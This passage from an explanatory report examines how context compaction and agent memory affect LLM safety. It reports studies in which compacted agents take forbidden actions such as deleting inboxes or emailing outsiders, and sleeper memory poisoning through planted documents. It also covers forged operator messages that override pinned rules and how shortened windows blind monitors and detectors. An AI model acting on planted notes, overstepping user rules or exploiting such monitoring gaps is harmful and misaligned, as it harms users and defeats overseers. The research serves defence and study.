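With the gate in place, none of the attacker's actions succeeded while the agent was reading a summary. The single success in the fifth row came from an attack that also worked without compaction. Forty episodes is a small sample. If they were independent, a true success rate of 7 percent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Moving the summary to a tool result worked equally well in this test, so the rent test is the stronger argument for the gate. In the rent test, the gate blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

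The table also shows that the agent completed 26 tasks from the user's messages alone but at most 19 with a summary. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, and a stronger summarizer might narrow the gap.

Fei and colleagues also attacked the gate directly in eight ways, with 76 transcripts each. In all 608 trials, the authorizer received either exactly the user's messages or nothing. The check took less than half a millisecond per request. OpenAI has since made a simpler change to Guardian, the program that reviews Codex's actions, so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. In Fei and colleagues' version of this rule, the authorizer received the same text as with the gate if everything stayed inside one program. The rule failed when user messages passed through a file the agent could edit, because it could not distinguish an original from a copy.

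The gate can't settle cases in which the user defers to a document. If she asks the assistant to follow the notice's instructions, her own words don't contain the right account, and the theorem's limit applies again. The operator would have to verify the notice's source, for example with a digital signature. The gate also treats text that the user pastes into her message as her own words. The secret keys must stay out of the agent's reach, which requires extra isolation if the agent can run code on the same computer. The evaluation replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet tested the gate in a commercial product.

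Other designs avoid part of the problem without authenticating messages. DRIFT filters out suspected injections before they reach the summary. In 20 episodes, 11 injections passed its filter, 4 reached the summary and 1 led to new permissions. CaMeL tracks permissions for individual pieces of data instead of deriving them from the request. The attacker succeeded against it in 3 of 36 episodes after compaction.

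### Memory that outlasts a reset

Many assistants save notes about a user, such as her preferences or current projects, and use them in later conversations. A reset removes the summary but can leave these notes in place, so a false note can still influence the assistant long after the document that caused it is gone.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. They tested six models with 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. Each document contained text designed to make the assistant save a false note about the user. For the attack to work, the assistant must save the note, a later conversation must retrieve it, and the model must act on it, so the chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

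P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

The ranges below run from the most to the least resistant model. "Related" means the later conversation was on the same topic as the false note.

| Stage | Notes meant to change the assistant's answers | Notes meant to change its use of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the model itself | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Saved by a separate memory program | 13.6–86.4% | 5.5–82.5% |
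| Retrieved in a related conversation | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Used in a related conversation, once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All three stages, related conversation | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| All three stages, unrelated conversation | 0–1.0% | 0–5.0% |

The best place to stop the attack is the first stage, when the model saves the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of saving notes about tool use, at 6.5 percent, but it acted on 60 percent of such notes once they were in a related conversation. By then the note looks like ordinary information about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated some attacks in the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked in each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so this confirms that the problem exists in those products but doesn't measure how common it is.

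Defences at the saving stage gave uneven results. One defence, an optimized instruction not to save notes on the authority of outside documents, cut the saving rate for the first kind of note to between 0 and 6.2 percent. When the attacker adapted to it, the rate rose to 64.6 percent on Kimi K2.6 and 15.2 percent on GPT-5.5.

Another defence combined a simpler instruction with markers around all outside text, so the model can see where that text came from when it decides what to save. On four models, it let through at most 3.4 percent of attacks, even when the attacks were adapted. But it let through 26.4 percent of adapted attacks on GPT-5.4 and 56.4 percent on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

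Detectors that read a model's internal numbers separated poisoned documents from clean ones with an AUC often above 0.95. All these documents contained instructions to save something. If the theorem on text-only systems is a guide, a false statement that merely resembles a genuine fact about the user would be harder to catch.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted text for longer, through sequences of up to 60 tasks. Their benchmark contains 155 sequences and supports five open-source memory systems. An attacker's text appears once, in a single tool result, and each later task starts with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieves. In 93 sequences that stayed within one area of work, such as banking, the agent was GPT-5.6 Luna:

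| Memory system | Planted text saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Attacker's goal met in later tasks | Met at least once in a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

A system can save planted text without later retrieving it. Graphiti saved nearly everything but retrieved short facts about how things are related, which often left out the planted text. Attackers who tuned the text to each system did better, achieving their goal at least once in 30 to 71 percent of sequences.

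The planted text could also multiply, because when the agent acted on it, the memory system saved a record of that task too. The attacker's goal then returned as part of the agent's own past work. With the tuned text, 63 percent of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included a later copy, and 13 percent included only later copies. Deleting the original note would not have removed these copies, and finding them all requires a record of how each note was created. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make the attacker's goal look like established practice.

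A large store of harmless memories weakened the attack but rarely stopped it. Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations and used sequences that mixed several areas of work. The attacker then achieved their goal in at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, the attacker still achieved it at least once in 45 percent of sequences. Yang and colleagues tested no defences and leave that to future work.

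### When the user is the source

In all these studies, the user is trusted and the manipulation is in a document. No published study seems to have tested what happens when a model summarizes a chat in which the user was the manipulator. Wei and colleagues replayed such chats with earlier turns removed, but didn't replace those turns with a summary. The published evidence therefore doesn't show how often the loyalty price would survive compaction.

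The closest evidence is about users who were honestly mistaken. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a user voiced a wrong belief about science, medicine or a moral question. A model then answered a related question, given either the full chat or a memory system's notes. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken answer.

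On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7 percent of cases with the full chat and in 41.2 percent with notes from Mem0. With notes from two other memory systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3 and 18.1 percent. On science and medicine, the rates were much lower: 1.1 percent with the full chat and 2.6 to 3.7 percent with notes. Mem0 mostly saved what the user had claimed and left out the assistant's objections, so whether the assistant had supported or criticized the mistake made almost no difference. But when the user took the mistake back, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9 percent.

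Replacing the notes with a summary that kept track of who had said what cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0 to 12.8 percent, still about twice the 6.1 percent measured with the full chat in the same series of tests. In another variant, Bensal and colleagues relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would process them. The rate fell to 20.3 percent, even though the notes now attributed the objections to the user. A correction of a factual or moral error can therefore help even when it is attributed to the wrong person, but a permission is valid only if the right person gave it.

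These users weren't trying to wear down a refusal, and by the end of the shop conversation the assistant had stopped objecting. *PersistBench* (2026) found that models echo a user's stored beliefs without further pressure, which suggests that a saved loyalty price could keep affecting replies even if the customer stopped insisting on it. A summary with correct labels might record that the customer asked for 30 percent off and that the assistant first refused, then agreed. The assistant might then follow either the agreement or the refusal in its next reply, probably depending on the model, as it did when Jordan varied what came before a request.

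Authenticating the customer's messages wouldn't help the shop either, because she did write them. A gate would preserve her mentions of the loyalty price word for word through every compaction. Only the shop can authorize a discount, so the program that approves prices should read the 10 percent limit from the operator's own rules and treat both the customer's messages and the summary as requests.

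## What summaries leave out: rules, refusals and warnings

Compaction can keep the loyalty price but drop the customer's instruction about her address and the assistant's refusal. By turn 10 the task is to sell a grinder for $56, and a summary can describe that task completely without mentioning the instruction or the refusal.

Compactors are built to keep work going. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes the summary as a prediction of what the session will need. It is easy to predict that the session will need the goal and the next step, but a rule such as "don't order until I confirm" matters only when the model might break it, which may be long after the compactor writes the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that compactors drop rules first because a model can continue a task without them, though not correctly.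 Lost progress is also easier to recover than a lost rule. A coding agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the user's rule may exist only in the conversation.

### The same request before and after compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what happens when a rule goes missing. Each test session had four stages:

1. An early turn states a rule, for example that the agent must never email anyone outside the company.
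2. Harmless work fills the conversation.
3. The harness compacts the history.
4. The user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer.

A program then checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

No model broke the rule when it was in the full history. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of episodes. GLM-5.1 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 each did in 59 percent. When Chen never stated the rule, the rate was 47 percent, so on average the summaries preserved some of the protection. DeepSeek did worse after compaction (16 of 27 episodes) than with no rule (10 of 27). Chen stresses this difference, but it could easily be chance.

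For five of the models, another model judged whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it was still there and in 38 percent of the 315 where it was missing. Summaries that kept the rule may also differ in other ways from those that dropped it, so Chen also edited summaries by hand. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60 percent of episodes, and putting the rule back brought the rate to zero.

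*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with five models. Agents took unauthorized actions in 87 percent of sessions when the summary omitted the limits on what they could do, and in none when the summary kept them. A permitted way to finish the task was always available. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87 percent doesn't measure how often compactors lose them.

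Text planted in a document or tool result can also cause a compactor to delete a rule.

### Company rules and common norms

The effect depended heavily on the kind of rule:

| Forbidden action | Kind of rule | Added violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an email in a language other than English | Company | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | Company | 62 |
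| Sending a report through the wrong channel | Company | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | Company | 43 |
| Working outside the approved server region | Company | 33 |
| Deleting a production database | Common norm | 14 |
| Reading a secret access key | Common norm | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | Common norm | 0 |
| Turning off security logs | Common norm | 0 |

Compaction added 50 points on average for the company rules and 6 for the common norms. Training has taught the models to be wary of leaking a social security number, so they often refuse even if the rule is gone. But they haven't been trained on this company's $100 cap on purchases. A safety test that uses only common norms would therefore miss most of the problem.

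The shop's 10 percent limit is a company rule, but it is in the system prompt, which compaction doesn't change. In a smaller test with three models and the five company rules, Chen put each rule in different parts of the input. Compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when a user had given the rule as a standing instruction, 45 when the rule came from saved memory and 33 when it came from a tool result. The customer's instruction about her address is a standing user instruction, the type with the largest increase.

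### Who writes the summary, and how short it is

Chen then had three models write summaries for one another, using the company rules. Each cell in the table shows the share of 15 episodes that had a violation.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

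GLM's good record in the main test evidently came from its own summaries, because it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the compactor and not on the agent. The first row fits that conclusion less well, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33 to 93 percent depending on the agent. Both matter, though all the agents were safe with a careful compactor and none were with a careless one.

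Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. The main result, a 30 percent violation rate, is close to the rate for 15 words, so it probably reflects unusually harsh compaction. But a ready-made tool, the summarizer in the agent-memory library LangMem, did no better. With it, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95 percent of 20 episodes and GLM in 70 percent.

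### How many rules survive one compaction

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines standing instructions from users, which it calls side constraints. It begins with an incident from February 2026, when Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that the agent OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the paper's version of this incident, an agent suggests emails to delete and is instructed not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction.

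Only 25 of the 100 summaries had kept the instruction. That implies deletions in 8 percent of the sessions where it survived and in about 37 percent of those where it was lost (28 of 75), almost the same as Chen's 38 percent.

Across their larger tests, which covered very different methods, the compactors kept 17 percent of the instructions on average. A window of the latest five turns and a program that deletes less informative words kept almost none, while GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7 and 98 percent depending on the setting. Wang and colleagues built many of the long histories by joining separate conversations, on average 128 of them for the ordinary chats, so a compactor might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applying. This can't fully explain the losses, since retention averaged only 5.4 percent in research sessions that were not joined from pieces.

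Two other studies found smaller losses. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress 20 real agent configuration files to half their length, using Claude Code's compaction command. The compressed files kept 53 percent of the safety rules. Salle and colleagues ran three frontier models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, and the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules. They also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions containing 269 user instructions.

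| What the researchers counted | Kept after one compaction |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to long sessions, average of several compactors (Wang and colleagues) | 17% |
| Constraints already present in coding sessions, best compactor (Wang and colleagues) | 28.6% |
| Safety rules in configuration files, text halved (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 53% |
| Rules against cheating, three frontier models (Salle and colleagues) | 69% |
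| Instructions about how to work or what not to touch, real sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 64% and 63% |
| Instructions about what to build, real sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 94% |

In the real sessions, compactors lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions about what to build. The overall figure of 81 percent does not show this difference. An operator with a current model would probably lose about a third of the users' prohibitions at the first compaction. That is much better than the 17 percent figure suggests, but it is still too many if one of the prohibitions protects an inbox.

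Compactors can drop rules even when asked to keep them. Salle and colleagues' prompt asked for constraints that should persist, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' prompt asked for every safety rule word for word. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed specifically at side constraints, but retention in the ordinary chats was still below 40 percent. Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive. Introducing it as "an important constraint" raised retention from 24 to 38 percent with one compactor in tool-use sessions, and instructions near the end of the history generally survived more often.

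A lost rule also doesn't always lead to a violation. The models in Salle and colleagues' programming tasks sometimes cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain why they started. The researchers suggest that breaking a rule may even cause a model to leave it out of the summary, because a model that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

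### Why five rounds do less damage than expected

Zerhoudi and colleagues repeated the compression, halving the text each time. After five rounds, 10 percent of the safety rules remained. If every rule had the same 53 percent chance of surviving each round, independently of the rounds before, the share would be

0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percent. The rules that survived the first round must have done better later on. To get from 53 to 10 percent in four rounds, they had to survive each one about 66 percent of the time.

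The simplest explanation is that some rules are easier to keep than others. When rules differ in their chance of surviving a round, more of them survive five rounds, on average, than if every rule had the average chance. Suppose half the rules survive each round with probability 0.72 and the other half with probability 0.34. The average survival rate is then 0.53 after one round and 0.10 after five, as in the experiment, and almost all the rules that survive five rounds come from the first half. That half might include short, blunt prohibitions, while rules phrased as passing remarks might fall in the second.

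Alternatively, summaries may settle into a stable form, with rules in a list that the next compactor copies. The data don't show which explanation is right, and 20 configurations is a small sample. Zerhoudi and colleagues also truncated any summary that exceeded its length limit before they counted the rules, so some of the "lost" rules may have been in the text they cut off.

Salle and colleagues' results support this. If each rule had a 69 percent chance of surviving each round, under 3 percent of the rules would remain after ten rounds, but about 36 percent did. Differences between models explain part of this gap. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. An operator therefore can't calculate the loss after many compactions from the loss after one. Repeated compaction still does harm. In Chen's tests, violations rose from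 0 to 78 percent over four rounds.

### Longer conversations get similar summaries

Summaries don't grow in proportion to the conversation. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, gave four open-weight models texts of different lengths to summarize:

| Length of the text (tokens) | Average length of the summary (tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|
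| 2,048 | 981 | 48% |
| 8,192 | 1,297 | 16% |
| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3% |

Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one barely changed its length. Cim and colleagues suspect that the models learned from training data how long a summary usually is. As a conversation grows, a rule from turn 1 therefore has to share about the same space with more material. Wang and colleagues found that retention fell as tool-use sessions got longer, from at best about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens to 36 percent at 100,000 tokens with one of the better compactors.

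In the agent tasks of *CompAct-Bench* (2026), the amount of text before compaction had almost no correlation with whether the agent later succeeded. But success in those tasks meant completing the work, which depends on the kind of information that compactors favour.

When Cim and colleagues summarized the same text ten times with the same prompt, the summaries varied in length and content, usually more for longer texts. An operator who finds a rule in one summary therefore can't assume the next one will include it.

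Compacting earlier, while the history is still short, would leave more room for each rule but require more rounds of compaction. Cim and colleagues' method splits the history into blocks and summarizes them in parallel, so the total summary grows with the conversation. That might avoid the trade-off, but they tested the method for speed and control over length, not for whether rules survive.

### Leaving the history alone has a cost too

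*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) shows why never compacting isn't safe either, although it would avoid these problems. The agents investigated a simulated server fault, and in turn 2 they read a policy file with eight rules. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. The file stayed in the context, and nobody tried to manipulate the agents.

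Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of sessions at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so an operator who checked only for that number would have missed the decline. Qwen 3.5 went from following the same ban 60 percent of the time to 10 percent, while Gemma 4 31B never broke it in these runs.

The evidence is thin for Gamage's general conclusion that prohibitions weaken while requirements hold. Most of the decline was in the ban on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, but the bans on the word "however" and on the first person held up well in all four models with detailed data. Qwen left out a required closing tag in more than half of its replies at every depth. Gamage also used formatting rules, because a program can check them exactly, so it is untested whether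 a ban on revealing passwords would weaken at the same rate.

There are two possible causes. Gamage favours the view that the rule gets less of the model's attention as other text piles up. But once a model has used bullet points, it may also copy them from its own earlier reply. If copying is the main cause, removing old replies would help. If reduced attention is the main cause, any shortening of the conversation that keeps the rule would help.

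Chen found no violations with the full history, but the uncut history in Chen's length test had about 5,900 tokens, compared with up to 35,000 in Gamage's sessions. For long conversations, Gamage recommends restating the rules every seven turns or sooner for Qwen 3.5 and every ten turns for Mistral Large 3.

### Pinning the rules

Restating a rule also works after compaction. Chen's version of pinning copies each rule into a separate list, puts the list back word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains it. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 percent of a 10,000-token history. Violations fell to zero on all seven models, including in the first tests with planted text.

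Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Agents with pinned rules carried out allowed requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, 99 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the full history. The difference may be because a clearly stated rule makes it easier to see what it permits.

Pinning failed when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, and violations rose to 17 percent. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules lowered the rate only to 10 percent. The model must infer who wrote a message from the text alone, and text-only authorizers have the same problem with forged account numbers. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules from outside the conversation.

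Something also has to find the rules before the harness can pin them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing instructions into a list. The lists contained over 90 percent of the instructions, and models given the lists followed the instructions 93 to 96 percent of the time. Reading only the user's messages takes little compute and prevents a planted web page from adding rules, but it misses rules that arrive in a document.

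Zerhoudi and colleagues classify every line of an agent's notes before any compression and keep the safety rules intact. After five rounds of compression, 96 percent of the rules were still there. If the rules don't fit in the available space, the system reports that compression would be unsafe instead of dropping some. The method protects only the rules that the classifier recognizes, and rules phrased as facts are hard to recognize. GPT-5.4 mini identified every rule phrased as a command, but only 62 percent of those phrased like "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking the model whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised this to 90 percent.

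A model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In the inbox test, restating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. When that happens, a restated rule conflicts with the summary's wrong description of the task. For the customer's address, the shop has a stronger option than pinning, which is to have the harness block the order tool until she has confirmed.

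### Refusals and disclosures of a crisis

None of these studies measured how often summaries drop a refusal, but there is reason to expect that they often do, because a refusal produces nothing the next step needs and a later agreement makes it look out of date. *CompAct-Bench* found that compactors sometimes reopen options the agent had already ruled out, and one of the memory systems described earlier mostly left out the assistant's objections. In the shop conversation, the summary "the customer asked about a discount and agreed a price of $56" would be accurate even though it omits the refusal. Whether leaving it out makes the next concession more likely depends on the model, as in Jordan's tests.

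Losing a warning from the user can matter far more. Suppose someone tells a chat model early on that she has been thinking about suicide, and much later asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous. The model can recognize the question as a sign of danger if her disclosure is still in its context, but the question looks routine if a summary records only that they talked about trouble sleeping. Keeping a list of standing instructions wouldn't help, because her disclosure isn't an instruction. Like the penicillin allergy, it is a fact that changes which answers are safe.

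OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), writing that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI attributed this to safety training weakening as a conversation grows, which resembles Gamage's finding more than a loss through compaction.

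In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses in such conversations. According to The Decoder, the company said the model was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a summary with the opposite purpose to compaction. A model trained for safety work writes short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not to personalize replies.

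Together with new training, the notes improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others, on the default model of the time. Within single long conversations, the gains were 50 and 16 percent, respectively. OpenAI ran its own tests on deliberately difficult cases. It doesn't report the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90, and it doesn't separate the effect of the notes from that of the training.

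In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note could make the model treat an ordinary question as a sign of crisis. The ratings cover only the notes the model wrote, so they don't count disclosures it failed to note.

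## What investigators lose when the history is shortened

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper notices two months later that the assistant sold an $80 grinder for $56. Whoever investigates the sale can only use the text that still exists, and the shop may have shortened the conversation since then.

Shortening the working context destroys evidence only if nobody keeps the full transcript in another file. Privacy is a better reason than cost for not keeping it, because a million tokens of text take up roughly four megabytes, which cost a tiny fraction of a cent per month to store.

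### What an investigator has to reconstruct

To explain a gradual manipulation, an investigator needs:

1. The order of the turns. The $56 was arithmetic in turn 6 and a price by turn 7. If the assistant had offered a loyalty price first, the fault would lie with the shop.
2. The exact words. The customer asked what the grinder would cost at 30 percent off, and a paraphrase can easily turn that question into a request.
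3. Who wrote what. The 30 percent could have come from the customer, the assistant or a supplier's web page.
4. The model's refusals. The refusal in turn 3 shows that the assistant once applied the rule, so the investigator can look for what changed afterwards.
5. What the model saw at each step. With a window of four user messages, the refusal had dropped out by turn 7. Someone who reads the full transcript could conclude that the assistant ignored its own refusal, when the refusal was no longer in its context.

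The table shows what remains if the shortened context is the only surviving record of the ten turns.

| Evidence | Truncation to turns 7–10 | Rewinding to turn 3 | Readable compaction of turns 1–8 | Encrypted compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of turns | Turns 7–10 | Turns 1–3 | Turns 9–10, and any order given in the summary | Retained messages only |
| Exact words | Turns 7–10 | Turns 1–3 | Turns 9–10, and any quotations | Retained messages only |
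| Who wrote what | Turns 7–10 | Turns 1–3 | Turns 9–10, often unclear in the summary | Retained messages only |
| Refusal in turn 3 | Gone | Kept | Only if the summary mentions it | Unreadable |
| What the model saw | Next reply only | Turns 1–3 and the next reply | Next reply only | Partly unreadable |

Rewinding destroys the most evidence when it works best as a defence. Going back to turn 3 removes all the manipulation. The remaining text shows a customer who asked for a discount and an assistant that refused, with nothing to explain the order.

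A complete transcript doesn't by itself show what the model saw. After truncation, an investigator can work this out from the transcript and the truncation rule, because the same rule always drops the same turns. After compaction, the investigator can't reliably recreate the summary, because Cim and colleagues got different summaries when they ran the same prompt on the same text. The harness therefore has to save each summary when the compactor writes it.

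### How current products treat the earlier turns

Anthropic's context editing clears old tool results without destroying the evidence, because the customer's program keeps the full history. Each response also gives the number of tool results and tokens the API cleared, for example eight results totalling 50,000 tokens. It doesn't list the individual results, but the API clears the oldest first, so an investigator who knows the settings can usually identify them.

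After Anthropic's automatic compaction, the summary is readable and the older turns stay in the stored messages unless the program deletes them. The version in Anthropic's software development kit replaces the whole message history with the summary. If a tool call is still waiting for its result when compaction starts, the kit removes the call before the model writes the summary, and the model repeats it later if it still needs it. The surviving messages could then show one call where the model made two, which matters if the tool places orders.

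OpenAI's encrypted summaries make a separate log more important. OpenAI tells developers they can drop everything before the latest encrypted item to keep requests small. A program that does this without keeping a separate log deletes its own readable copy of the earlier conversation.

Some messages may stay readable. According to documentation a developer quotes in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the version of compaction that developers call separately kept every user message word for word and replaced the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. OpenAI's current guide mentions only that the result can include items from the earlier context. If the shop had only a record like the one in the quoted documentation, the investigator could read all ten of the customer's messages, including the mentions of a loyalty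 price, but would not see the assistant's answers, including the refusal and later agreement.

A developer in the thread also reported that OpenAI's dashboard logs showed only a list of inputs, with no sign of the compaction. When the developer asked the model about something that was now only in the encrypted item, it answered accurately. An investigator could question the model the same way, but the answer would be new text that the manipulation under investigation might have shaped, and the investigator would have no original to check it against.

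Another participant reported that each stored response refers to the one before it, so deleting a response in the middle cuts off the earlier history. An operator who deletes a single suspicious reply from OpenAI's servers could therefore also lose access to the turns that led up to it.

### What the providers store

An investigator whose own records are incomplete might turn to the company that runs the model. Its default storage periods are short.

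| Service | Conversation text the provider keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API, default | Stored responses; logs for detecting abuse | At least 30 days; up to 30 days |
| OpenAI Chat Completions API, default | Logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI conversation objects | The conversation's items | Until someone deletes them |
| OpenAI with zero data retention | None on eligible services, with exceptions | – |
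| Anthropic API, default | None | – |
| Anthropic's Covered Models | Prompts and replies | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic with zero data retention | None after the reply, with exceptions | – |

The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's guide to data controls, and most of the others come from Anthropic's *API and data retention*. According to the Anthropic page, conversation content is not stored by default, but the page refers customers to a separate policy for standard terms, and 30 days of storage is labelled "standard" in a setting in Anthropic's console, so the default needs checking in each case. Covered Models are those that Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, including Claude Fable 5.2.

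After two months, the bookkeeper could expect to find the chat on a provider's servers only if the shop had used OpenAI's conversation objects. Some other products keep text much longer. For organizations that use its Compliance API, Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines for six years by default.

Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. OpenAI offers this to approved customers and holds them responsible for whether their users follow its rules. It then treats every request as if the developer had asked it not to store the response. The agreement doesn't cover conversation objects, and OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. For particular customers and models, it can also introduce "Safety Retention", under which its staff may read conversations that its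 classifiers flag. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero data retention.

A conversation that sets off an alarm may be kept for years, while one that escalates slowly enough to avoid an alarm may exist only in the operator's records. Encrypted compaction makes this gap worse because, with storage turned off, OpenAI retains nothing from server-side compaction, and the customer has the only copy of the encrypted item but can't read it.

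### A monitor that can stop an agent

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions. It reviews the agent's reasoning and actions when the agent does things like send out sensitive data or make destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation. The system is designed to catch agents that misread their instructions, but manipulation can lead to the same actions, such as when a planted instruction makes an agent send private files to a stranger.

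The monitor covers OpenAI's Astra models, but what it can do depends on how a program carries the history from one request to the next:

| Request | Monitored? | Can the monitor stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with saved reasoning, a WebSocket (a connection that stays open between requests) or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, but it can send alerts |
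| Chat Completions API | No | No |

In the first case, OpenAI can recognize a later request as part of the same conversation and block it. A harness that truncates the history itself and sends the rest as ordinary text falls into the second row, so it may receive a warning, but nothing stops the agent automatically. OpenAI's user help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists only the first kind of request as monitored. An operator who relies on alerts for the second kind should test that they arrive.

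The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may finish before the stop takes effect, and stopping doesn't undo it. In ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, the user can often open the findings, compare them with what they wanted and, in some cases, let the agent continue. On mobile devices and under zero data retention, OpenAI may be unable to give a detailed explanation, and the user can't resume the chat. Stopped API conversations can't be resumed either.

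Organizations can have alerts sent to their own servers. An alert identifies the request and may include a reason, which at most describes the category and is empty under zero data retention. An alert marked as paused confirms that OpenAI registered a block but doesn't prove that the agent stopped. OpenAI warns that alerts are not "a complete audit history" and tells developers to preserve the request and response IDs, the tool calls and their own records. A customer with zero data retention may learn from the monitor that something looked wrong but needs those records to find out what it was.

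### A slow escalation in a short window

An automatic detector that receives only the shortened context has the same problem as the investigator. If two histories H and H′ shorten to the same text, so that

C(H) = C(H′)

then the detector has no basis for telling them apart. Suppose a harness keeps only turns 9 and 10, in which the customer asks whether the loyalty price still holds and then orders. In one history, she introduced the price herself over several turns. In another, the shop's manager joined the chat in turn 5 and approved it as an apology for a broken grinder. The detector has to give both the same score, although only one of them is manipulation.

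A short window can also miss gradual escalation. Suppose a detector rates the risk of each turn and raises an alarm when the rating has risen by 2 points. If the rating is 1 in turn 1 and rises by a third of a point each turn, a detector that sees the full transcript raises the alarm at turn 7. A detector that sees only the last four turns never raises it, however long the conversation continues at that pace, because the rating rises by only 1 point within the window.

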